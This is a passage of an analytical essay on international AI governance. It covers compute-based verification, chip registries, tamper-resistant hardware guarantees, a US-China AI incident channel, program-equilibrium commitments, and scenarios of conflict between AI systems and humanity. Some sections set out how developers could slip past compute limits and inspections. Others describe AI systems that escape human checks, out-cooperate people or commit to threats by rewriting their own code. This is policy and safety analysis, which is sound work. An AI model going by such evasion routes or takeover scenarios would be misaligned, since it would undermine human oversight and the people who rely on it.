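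Other countries would also react to how a leading AI power was governed. In the earlier example based on Patell and Guest's model, American reassurance lowered to 50 per cent the chance that the United States would abuse a decisive lead, which was just enough to stop a rival from attacking. If a coup raised that chance to only 60 per cent, the rival would attack. Laws that let courts and a legislature restrain the people in charge of AI could therefore make a country safer from foreign attack as well as safer at home, provided its rivals could see that the laws worked.

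## Verification, incident channels and shared institutions

A government can pass laws that restrain its AI projects, but its rivals can't see from outside whether the people in its data centres obey them. Rivals have the same trouble checking promises to slow down or to test models before using them. Verification means checking that parties to an agreement do what they promised. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with compute, because chips and the buildings that house them are much easier to find than software.

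*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to focus AI governance on computing power. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can deny someone chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computing power is easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making the chips.

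### What a large training run gives away

Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other before training any model with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden chose the same figure in 2023, when he ordered American companies to report their largest training runs, though Trump revoked the order in 2025. A chip comparable to an H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs:

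10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

Each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including memory, networking and cooling, so the run draws roughly 40 megawatts. That is about a twentieth of San Diego's average power demand.

A new site of this size is hard to hide completely. Satellites can photograph its construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Epoch AI already makes estimates from such material without government help. But if an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, a site that seems to draw 40 megawatts could draw anywhere from 29 to 56, and many factories use that much power.

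An agreement could add information that satellites can't provide. Each government could declare its large data centres and the number of chips in them. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, which would record where each chip goes after it leaves the factory. Inspectors could pick chips at random and check that they were at their registered locations. A chip can also help prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from that computer.

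Declarations don't reveal sites that a government leaves out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. Finding hidden sites depends more on spies and on people who know about the project. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. An engineer could similarly report a secret training run, although this would be far more dangerous in China than in the United States.

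Several weak methods of detection can add up to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in any year, chip records 20 per cent, whistleblowers 20 per cent and spies 30 per cent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one method exposes the project is 69 per cent in one year and 90 per cent in two. If the project takes only six months, the chance falls to 44 per cent.

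### How a developer could get round a limit

The chip calculation assumes a single site, a deadline of 100 days and today's methods. A developer could change any of these.

| How the developer trains the model | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| One site, a full year | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 29 sites, 100 days | 1,000 at each | 1.4 MW at each |
| One site, 100 days, after five years of better algorithms | 120 | 0.17 MW |

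A developer that takes a full year to train a model may find it out of date by the end. Spreading the work over many sites is difficult because chips normally have to exchange data constantly during training. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed, with small models, that groups of chips could exchange updates 500 times less often and still train about as well. A site that draws 1.4 megawatts is no more conspicuous from the air than a hospital. A chip registry would still be useful, because 29,000 chips would be missing from their proper places wherever the developer had put them.

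Better algorithms are a more serious problem. The last row uses the earlier assumption that training becomes three times as efficient every year, or 243 times over five years. The necessary chips would then fit into a few racks in an office building. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would soon have to monitor thousands of universities and small companies.

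A limit on compute could still slow the leading developers, because the most capable model at any time will probably need the most compute, but it can't keep everyone below a fixed level of capability for long. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models may be dangerous even though they need little compute, so governments would need other safeguards against those.

### Checking what the chips are doing

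A developer could also break the limit inside a declared data centre. The largest site Epoch AI had recorded by May 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, could complete the whole run in less than four days. The developer could use the site to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year, and satellite pictures would not show the difference between the two uses.

Inspectors would therefore need records of the work itself. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model during training. Inspectors would later choose a stage of the training, repeat it with the developer's data and code, and check whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a country used 29,000 of its million registered chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 would have a 95 per cent chance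 of including at least one of those 29,000.

The model and its training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors might have to do this on a sealed computer that stays in the building and gives them only the result. Both sides would have to trust that computer. Sastry and colleagues discuss a cruder option, which is to limit the connections between chips. Large training runs need much faster connections than chatbots do, so inspectors could learn a good deal by looking at the cables, without seeing the model.

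Governments could already monitor buildings, power and chip sales, but they are much less ready to check what computers are running. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. However, engineers still had to build and test much of the technology.

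Verification could also do some harm. A registry of large data centres would give a list of targets to any state considering sabotage. Verification could also make a close race less safe by showing developers that they are nearly level, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Inspectors could reduce both problems by reporting only whether a country had kept to the limit.

### Building an agreement into the chips

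*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious approach. Each AI chip would come with a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant casing, and the chip would disable itself if someone tried to open the casing. The processor could produce evidence of what the chip had done, which a foreign government could check, and it could block work that an agreement forbids. For example, it might certify that a chip had spent March serving customers, or stop the chip from joining a training run above 10^26 operations unless the run had the required approvals.

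Governments could use this to check that developers had tested a model before releasing it, or to learn something about military AI without entering a military site. Aarne and Petrie also consider guarantees about the balance of power and each country's sovereignty. The first kind could, for instance, hold two rivals' frontier computing to an agreed ratio. This would address the commitment problem directly, because a country that became stronger could not break its promise just by changing its mind.

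But a count of operations doesn't show whether they are helping to design a vaccine or a weapon, so the processor would have to rely on indirect rules, such as allowing only models that had passed certain tests. The leading country could also build new chips without the processor. If that took three years, its rivals would have about three years' notice, which is valuable but much less than a permanent guarantee.

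Neither the United States nor China would readily trust a security chip that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard. They suggest that each side could contribute its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. They think this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Each side could also design the casing for the other's chips, since it would want that casing to be hard to open.

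Someone might still tamper with chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each side watch production and that testers examine about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If an attacker has slipped in 1,000 bad chips, the testers have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. They would almost certainly pick one if there were 29,000, enough for the training run above. But with ten bad chips the chance is only 1 per cent, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a single bad chip may be enough to steal a powerful model. Sampling would therefore protect much better against secret training than against theft.

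The processor could itself be used as a weapon, because a country that found a flaw in the licensing system might be able to switch off its rival's chips in a crisis. This could also shut down hospitals and banks that relied on them. Requiring every bloc to approve changes would reduce this danger but make it hard to respond to new threats. A government could also use the same technology to decide which of its own citizens may use AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy.

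Parts of the technology already exist, including open designs for secure chips and carefully checked software. The casing is further behind because engineers know less about proving that a physical barrier is secure. Aarne and Petrie think governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly and reach a very high level of assurance given enough time. They were describing a proposal in April 2025, and new chip designs usually take years to reach mass production.

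Older chips would remain in use after that. If the world's AI computing power triples every year, chips made before the change will provide a third of it after one year and about 4 per cent after three. But today's largest site alone could run 26 of the example's training runs at once, so governments would have to track the old chips too.

### A channel for AI accidents

The United States and China are far from agreeing on any of this, but they have agreed to warn each other about accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see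 an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap. The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI in New York on 20 September, according to the Indonesian report *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), so the public record consists mainly of each government's summary. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and set up a dialogue on risks and benefits. China's version, quoted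 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, and Bessent described an understanding about human control of military AI. No written statement released after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

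Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He had previously resisted new restrictions. He gave no details or timetable for the guardrails, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By early December neither government had announced that the alert channel was working. Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), which would give them another chance to settle the details.

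### What would trigger an alert

The September announcements leave open what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one and who will receive the report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident that affects nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety bodies or new regulators handle less urgent cases.

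The threshold for using the channel could be set too low or too high. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and if every such case went through the channel, officials might stop paying attention. If the channel is only for disasters, it won't cover a stray agent that reads files in a Chinese ministry, even though that could look like spying.

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Triolo says both countries first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). That could help, but the promise is voluntary, and audits don't ensure that companies report a break-in within hours.

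Speed matters because a late explanation is hard to believe. In the earlier example of an intruder in a Chinese ministry during a crisis, China put the chance that American spies were responsible at about 91 per cent. Suppose that if a stray agent were responsible, the United States would warn China before China found the intruder 60 per cent of the time. If spies were responsible, it would do so only 5 per cent of the time, because a warning would ruin their operation. A warning should then lower China's estimate to about 45 per cent, and the lack of one should raise it to about 96 per cent. A channel can therefore make an innocent government look slightly guiltier if its companies are slow to notice what their agents have done.

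### Lessons from the Cold War hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. They used a teleprinter link rather than a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but didn't know their purpose, and an AI channel would be most useful in the same kind of case.

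The 1963 hotline did not define which events either side had to report. An agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open centres with permanent staff, who exchanged routine notices about missile tests and other matters. Like the hotline, the AI channel so far does not define which events must be reported, and it also lacks the hotline's equipment. To be much use, it will need equivalents of the 1971 and 1987 agreements, probably in less than the 24 years that passed between the hotline and the 1987 agreement.

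AI incidents are also harder to recognise than nuclear ones. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack, while a nuclear explosion would be recognised far sooner. Either side can also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Still, a channel demands little of either government, and neither has to slow its AI development to use it.

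### Why a leading country would join, and whether it would stay

Larger institutions would require larger concessions from the country in the lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, who thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An alert channel is compatible with both goals, but a limit on frontier AI would conflict with the second. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

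A simple example with invented numbers shows when the leader in a race to AGI might still join a joint arrangement. Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Racing carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster. The arrangement reduces that risk to 5 per cent and is worth 60 to the leader if disaster is avoided, so on average it is worth 57. If the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth about 53 on average and it should join. If its chance rises to 90 per cent, racing is worth about 64 and it should leave. The tipping point is about 77 per cent.

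If the leading country thinks racing carries only a 10 per cent risk of disaster, it won't join an agreement even with a 70 per cent chance of winning. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore do more to secure an agreement than better treaty wording. A country that joins while the race is close may also want to leave once it has pulled ahead, so the institution needs some way to penalise leaving.

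In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", a framework whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with other countries and use their control of chips to prevent non-members from undercutting the rules. The United States has a reason to join because its allies would adopt similar rules and help it restrict rivals' access to chips. It would also have a reason to stay because it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If losing access to them cut its chance of winning from 90 per cent back to 70, it would no longer gain by leaving.

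The difficulty for Chips for Peace is whether to include China. If China were excluded, it would see Chips for Peace as the existing export controls under another name, and would have the same reasons to build its own chips or act before it fell further behind. If China could join, access to chips would be a real reward for accepting inspections. But the United States would have to sell advanced chips to its main rival, and a new American rule restricted those chips further on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

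Other proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Since 1957 it has helped countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspected what they do with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and accept inspections only voluntarily. The leading states gave up so little that they had good reasons to join and stay. An AI agency on the same terms could help keep dangerous models away from smaller countries, but it would not reassure China and the United States about each other. Members can also leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

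Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a more modest pact on common AI standards at the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on a Politico report. He would need American and Chinese consent, and few people know what the pact would contain. Both countries might accept testing standards, since a country can follow them without giving up its lead.

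Joint development would be the most far-reaching measure. If the United States and China built the most capable AI together, neither would have to fear the other finishing first. Sastry and colleagues discuss such a project, as well as systems that require several parties to approve a risky training run. The nearest precedent is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and objected to punishments it could not veto. Each feared being vulnerable to the other during the transition.

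An AI project would have a further problem, because a member could leave with a copy of the model and everything its engineers had learned. The project could keep the model on shared chips and give each member the means to shut them down, as in the pooled system described earlier. That would make theft harder, but it could not erase what the engineers knew. A threat to withhold chips would also no longer work if a member learned to make its own, and an AI that was very good at engineering might help it do so.

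## Whether very capable agents could bind themselves to peace

A country can leave a treaty, and its rivals know this when they decide whether to sign. Commitments made through computer programs can sometimes be firmer, because others may be able to work out what a program will do by reading its code. Some researchers therefore hope that very capable AI could make agreements that people can't, either between AI systems or on behalf of governments.

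### Programs that read each other's code

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each country got 3 if both held back and 2 if both raced, but a country that raced alone got 4 and left the other with 0. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit a program that holds back if the two programs are identical and races otherwise. Each player then gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program races, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal.

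Tennenholtz also proves that, more generally, programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the other player tried to hurt it as much as possible. In this example, that minimum is 2. These outcomes include unfair deals. If A's program races 30 per cent of the time while B's always holds back, A gets 3.3 on average and B gets 2.1, so B still has no reason to switch. Reading each other's code makes a good deal possible but doesn't determine which deal the players will choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies cases in which they fail to choose the same one.

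Tennenholtz's program is fragile, because a stray comma would make two copies differ. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues designed programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

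*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method that uses simulation. The program holds back with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two such programs met, each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain would end after about 20 steps on average, and both would hold back. A program that always raced would exploit this one only 5 per cent of the time. It would get 2.1 on average, less than the 3 it would get by holding back.

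Language models can already play such games to some extent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict from a strategy's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time. They also had a model write programs for repeated games, with instructions to cooperate, to deceive or simply to score well. The deceptive programs exploited the cooperative ones only a little. In a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which successful types spread, a population of either cooperative or deceptive programs could be stable, even though the players could read each other's code in full.

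### Hidden code and later changes

A state could show its rival one program and run another. Even an honest state would struggle to reassure its rival by sharing its program, because nobody can reliably read a modern AI model's intentions from its weights. Patell and Guest note that countries can't yet prove to each other that their AI systems have particular properties. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing a system's code may be impractical.

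Partial knowledge may still help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated programs cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew more about each other. In the example above, a cheat gets 4 if the other side doesn't notice in time and 2 if it does, so cheating is worse than cooperating if the other side notices more than half the time. But if successful cheating brought a decisive strategic advantage worth 100, the other side would have to notice about 99 per cent of the time. Aarne and Petrie similarly warn that agreements relying only on verification become unstable if a brief breach could be decisive.

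A government could also replace its program a year after its rival had read it, whereas Tennenholtz's programs choose their actions as soon as the players submit them. To prevent this, the program would have to control something the government couldn't take back, such as the government's weapons or specially designed chips.

### Promises used as threats

An agent that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to carry out a threat. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

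In Fearon's model with the original costs, A would accept any share of the territory above 0.45, and B would let A have up to 0.75. If A's AI irreversibly commits to fight if offered less than 0.74, B does best to give in. B therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps to fight rather than let A have more than 0.46. If both make these commitments before either learns of the other's, they go to war, although both would have preferred any split that gave A between 0.45 and 0.75.

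This could happen even to AI systems with fairly good intentions. In Kokotajlo's example, two such systems each resolve to punish bullies but differ slightly on what counts as an unfair demand. They meet years later and end up in all-out war. He isn't certain the problem is big, but he thinks an AI could make drastic commitments much more easily than people can, by changing its own code. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) notes that states have had automated systems that could serve a similar purpose since the Cold War. Patell and Guest add that being able to make binding promises may invite coercion, since a rival can then demand one.

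Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for promises that are certain to make every player better off and that others can check by watching what happens. The players might give up certain actions, or let an exchange of announcements decide the outcome. A and B could agree that if their announced demands clash, they will split the territory 0.6 to 0.4 instead of fighting a war that would give them only 0.45 and 0.25. This works if both bargain as they would have with war at stake, but they may be tempted to demand more because a clash would do them less harm.

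### An AI enforcer between states

People within a country can sign contracts with strangers because courts will punish whoever breaks them. Rival great powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted with enough force to do the same, although the American states once handed control of war to a federal government. Some writers on AI think it could fill this gap. The rivals' AI systems would negotiate a settlement, and an AI with control of weapons would enforce it. This enforcer would not grow old or lose an election, and it could receive each side's military secrets without passing them on. A declining state would then have less reason to attack, because its rival could no longer break the deal after growing stronger.

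Two sides with opposed aims could still reach such a settlement, because the enforcer could make both accept the result of drawing lots. The exception is a state that values its rival's suffering as an end in itself, since it may prefer a war that harms both.

Both governments would have to trust the enforcer. Their AI systems might train it together and share custody, so that neither side could alter it alone. One side could still hide a flaw in it, but the governments don't need to trust it completely. In the earlier two-period example, A's chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and fighting at once is worth 1.3 to A. Suppose B gives A the whole good in the first period and promises 0.7 of it in the second. If the enforcer fails, A gets only 0.1 in the second period. A still prefers peace as long as the enforcer has more than a one in three chance of working.

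Rising stakes make this much harder. If AI makes the economy so much larger that the good is worth ten times as much in the second period, the same terms require an enforcer that works 92 per cent of the time. Faster progress also leaves less time to build one. A government that expects to lose everything may attack before the enforcer is ready, and one that expects to win everything has little reason to sign.

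Supporters answer that higher stakes also push governments to negotiate, and that small agreements could lead to larger ones. That is plausible if power shifts over decades, but much less so if it shifts over months, because leaders would first need long experience of relying on AI for important decisions.

### Whether the weak could survive beside the strong

Agreements would matter less if agents had nothing to gain by attacking weaker neighbours. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009), an AI researcher who trained as a physicist, argues that advanced technology might make this true. He imagines intelligent machines that can rearrange their own matter atom by atom. Such a machine would be compact and efficient unless it had enemies, in which case it would make itself so complicated and changeable that a rival would need a lot of resources to sense it, store a description of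 it and predict its behaviour.

Information matters so much because an attack works best when the target doesn't foresee it. Omohundro's *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation* gives the example of a projectile. If the target detects it in time and can respond, the target can keep the projectile's matter and energy and so gain from the attack.

The defender could also "encrypt" its energy, because energy is useful only to someone who knows where it is and what form it takes. For example, the defender could keep a row of tiny boxes, each with one gas molecule in either its left or its right half. Someone who knows which half can let the molecule push a piston and do a little work. To anyone else, the row is just warm gas. The owner could generate the whole pattern from a short secret key. A thief could look inside each box, but recording the results and later erasing them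 would use at least as much energy as the boxes would yield.

Finally, a defender can exploit problems that are easier to pose than to solve. A key with *n* binary digits takes only *n* digits to store, but an attacker who can only guess faces 2^n possibilities. If the attacker's computers become a million times faster, adding 20 digits to the key makes the defender as safe as before. A weak machine could also refuse to cooperate until a stronger one had used up computing power solving such a problem. The weak machine would need little computing power to check the answer.

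Omohundro thinks limiting a machine's memory could even discourage betrayal. If two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, both will defect in the last round, because nothing follows it. They have no reason to cooperate in the 99th round either, and so on back to the first. A machine with too little memory to count the rounds can't plan this, so it does better to keep cooperating. Its opponent might therefore protect itself by filling up the machine's memory. This seems a weak protection against a powerful machine, since counting to a million takes only 20 bits.

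If both sides defended themselves in all these ways, they would waste resources on a standoff that Omohundro calls "Mutually Assured Distraction". They would then have a reason to make peace by revealing their source code and proving how it would behave. Omohundro claims only that "some range" of weaker entities appears able to live beside stronger ones.

The argument works best if the attacker wants to capture something. Suppose an attack uses up 5 units of resources and the defences leave only 3 to take. An attacker that only wanted to steal would lose 2, so it would stay away. But if it also values its rival's disappearance at 4, it gains 2 and attacks. It can destroy energy without having the key needed to use it. Being hard to find still helps, but an attacker with enough weapons can destroy every place where the target might be, as in the earlier example of missile trucks.

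Nobody has proved that the necessary problems are hard. Omohundro assumes that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems they can't quickly solve. Most computer scientists believe it, but even a proof might not be enough, because it would show only that some cases are hard, and a defender needs problems that are hard in nearly every case. An attacker might also steal the key instead of solving the problem.

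Humans would benefit least from these defences, because they can't rearrange their atoms or move their cities. Missile submarines already rely on being hard to find, but they protect cities only by threatening retaliation.

### War between AI and humanity

People might one day be the weaker side. Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger systems because they might not bargain with people, just as people don't bargain with ants. His analysis may therefore apply only briefly if AI improves quickly. Even without a country of their own, the AI systems might start a civil war, perhaps in a state that had weak institutions and had treated them as slaves.

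Goldstein thinks the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between people and AI. AI's strength is hard to measure, and people may assume that AI will always be docile and see no need to bargain with it. AI could also gain power in sudden jumps, which are harder to bargain over than gradual shifts. Some disputes would be about power itself, such as whether AI may improve itself or must accept an off-switch, so any compromise would change the odds in the next dispute.

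He also explains why such a war might be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can often form this expectation without talking, by noticing an obvious line such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points.

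Focal points work best if both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. People would then have nothing comparable that they could agree not to attack in return for the safety of their own civilians.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI better, slowing its growth and making humans and AI more alike. AI could have its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or people could publish a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. Property rights and trade would give AI more to lose from a war, and a democratic AI government might be less likely to start one. Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein also suggests building varied AI systems that would find it hard to organise, but a government of their own would help them organise. Giving territory to a hostile AI would shift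 power towards it, and such a shift is one of his main reasons to expect war.

### Many agents that keep each other in check

AI systems that can read each other's code may cooperate more easily with each other than with people, whose intentions they can't read this way. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that AI could use this advantage to "out-cooperate" humans. It proposes bringing many different AI systems into the voluntary cooperation that already links people, companies and governments. No AI system would need perfect goals, because the others would keep it in check, much as the branches of the American government are supposed to restrain each other. An AI that was better than people at everything could still gain by concentrating on what it did best and buying other things from people.

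But gains from trade don't guarantee anyone a living. A person's work might be worth less than the food and energy they use, and an AI that could take those resources by force might not bother to trade.

The checks also depend on no agent becoming too large. If ten agents each have a tenth of the world's power, an aggressor may face nine others. Suppose instead that one agent has 45 per cent and five others have 11 per cent each. The five are stronger together, but if one stays out, the other four have only 44 per cent. Foresight Institute accepts that voluntary cooperation could break down once the rest of the world is not much bigger than a single agent. Omohundro wants limits on any individual's power and ways to prevent agents from colluding. Somebody would have to enforce those limits, and an AI that improved itself quickly might outgrow the others before they agreed to act.

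### Peace under a single power

A single power with enough force to disarm everyone else could end war between states. That power might be the winner of an AI race or an enforcer that rivals built together. States would have no reason to race or start preventive wars once none could hope to win. Earlier empires declined, split or lost to outsiders, but a power that relied on AI might have no outside rivals and no problem of succession, so the peace it imposed could last indefinitely.

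If a government could keep the peace permanently, its mistakes could last just as long. Suppose each new government has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyranny and lasts 20 years. Over 1,000 years, people would live under tyranny about a tenth of the time on average. If the first government were permanent, there would be a 10 per cent chance that tyranny lasted all 1,000 years. The expected time under tyranny is the same in both cases, but people who can replace a tyranny can also learn from it and make another less likely. The risk may be well above 10 per cent if the government won power by force, because such a contest favours people willing to seize control.

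An enforcer that rivals built together might be safer, since each would insist on limits. It could act only to prevent attacks. But its terms would reflect the balance of power when the rivals signed them. If the AI systems that negotiated the terms were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, two leaders could divide the world between them and have the enforcer protect the arrangement from their own citizens, who would have no foreign power to turn to for help.

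The founders could try to keep some control by making the agreement temporary or giving its members an off-switch. Either would let them correct a mistake, but would also weaken the promise. If the enforcer's authority ended after 20 years, a state that expected to be much weaker by then would still have a reason to fight instead of signing. If any two of five members could shut the enforcer down, two that had grown strong could switch it off and attack the other three.
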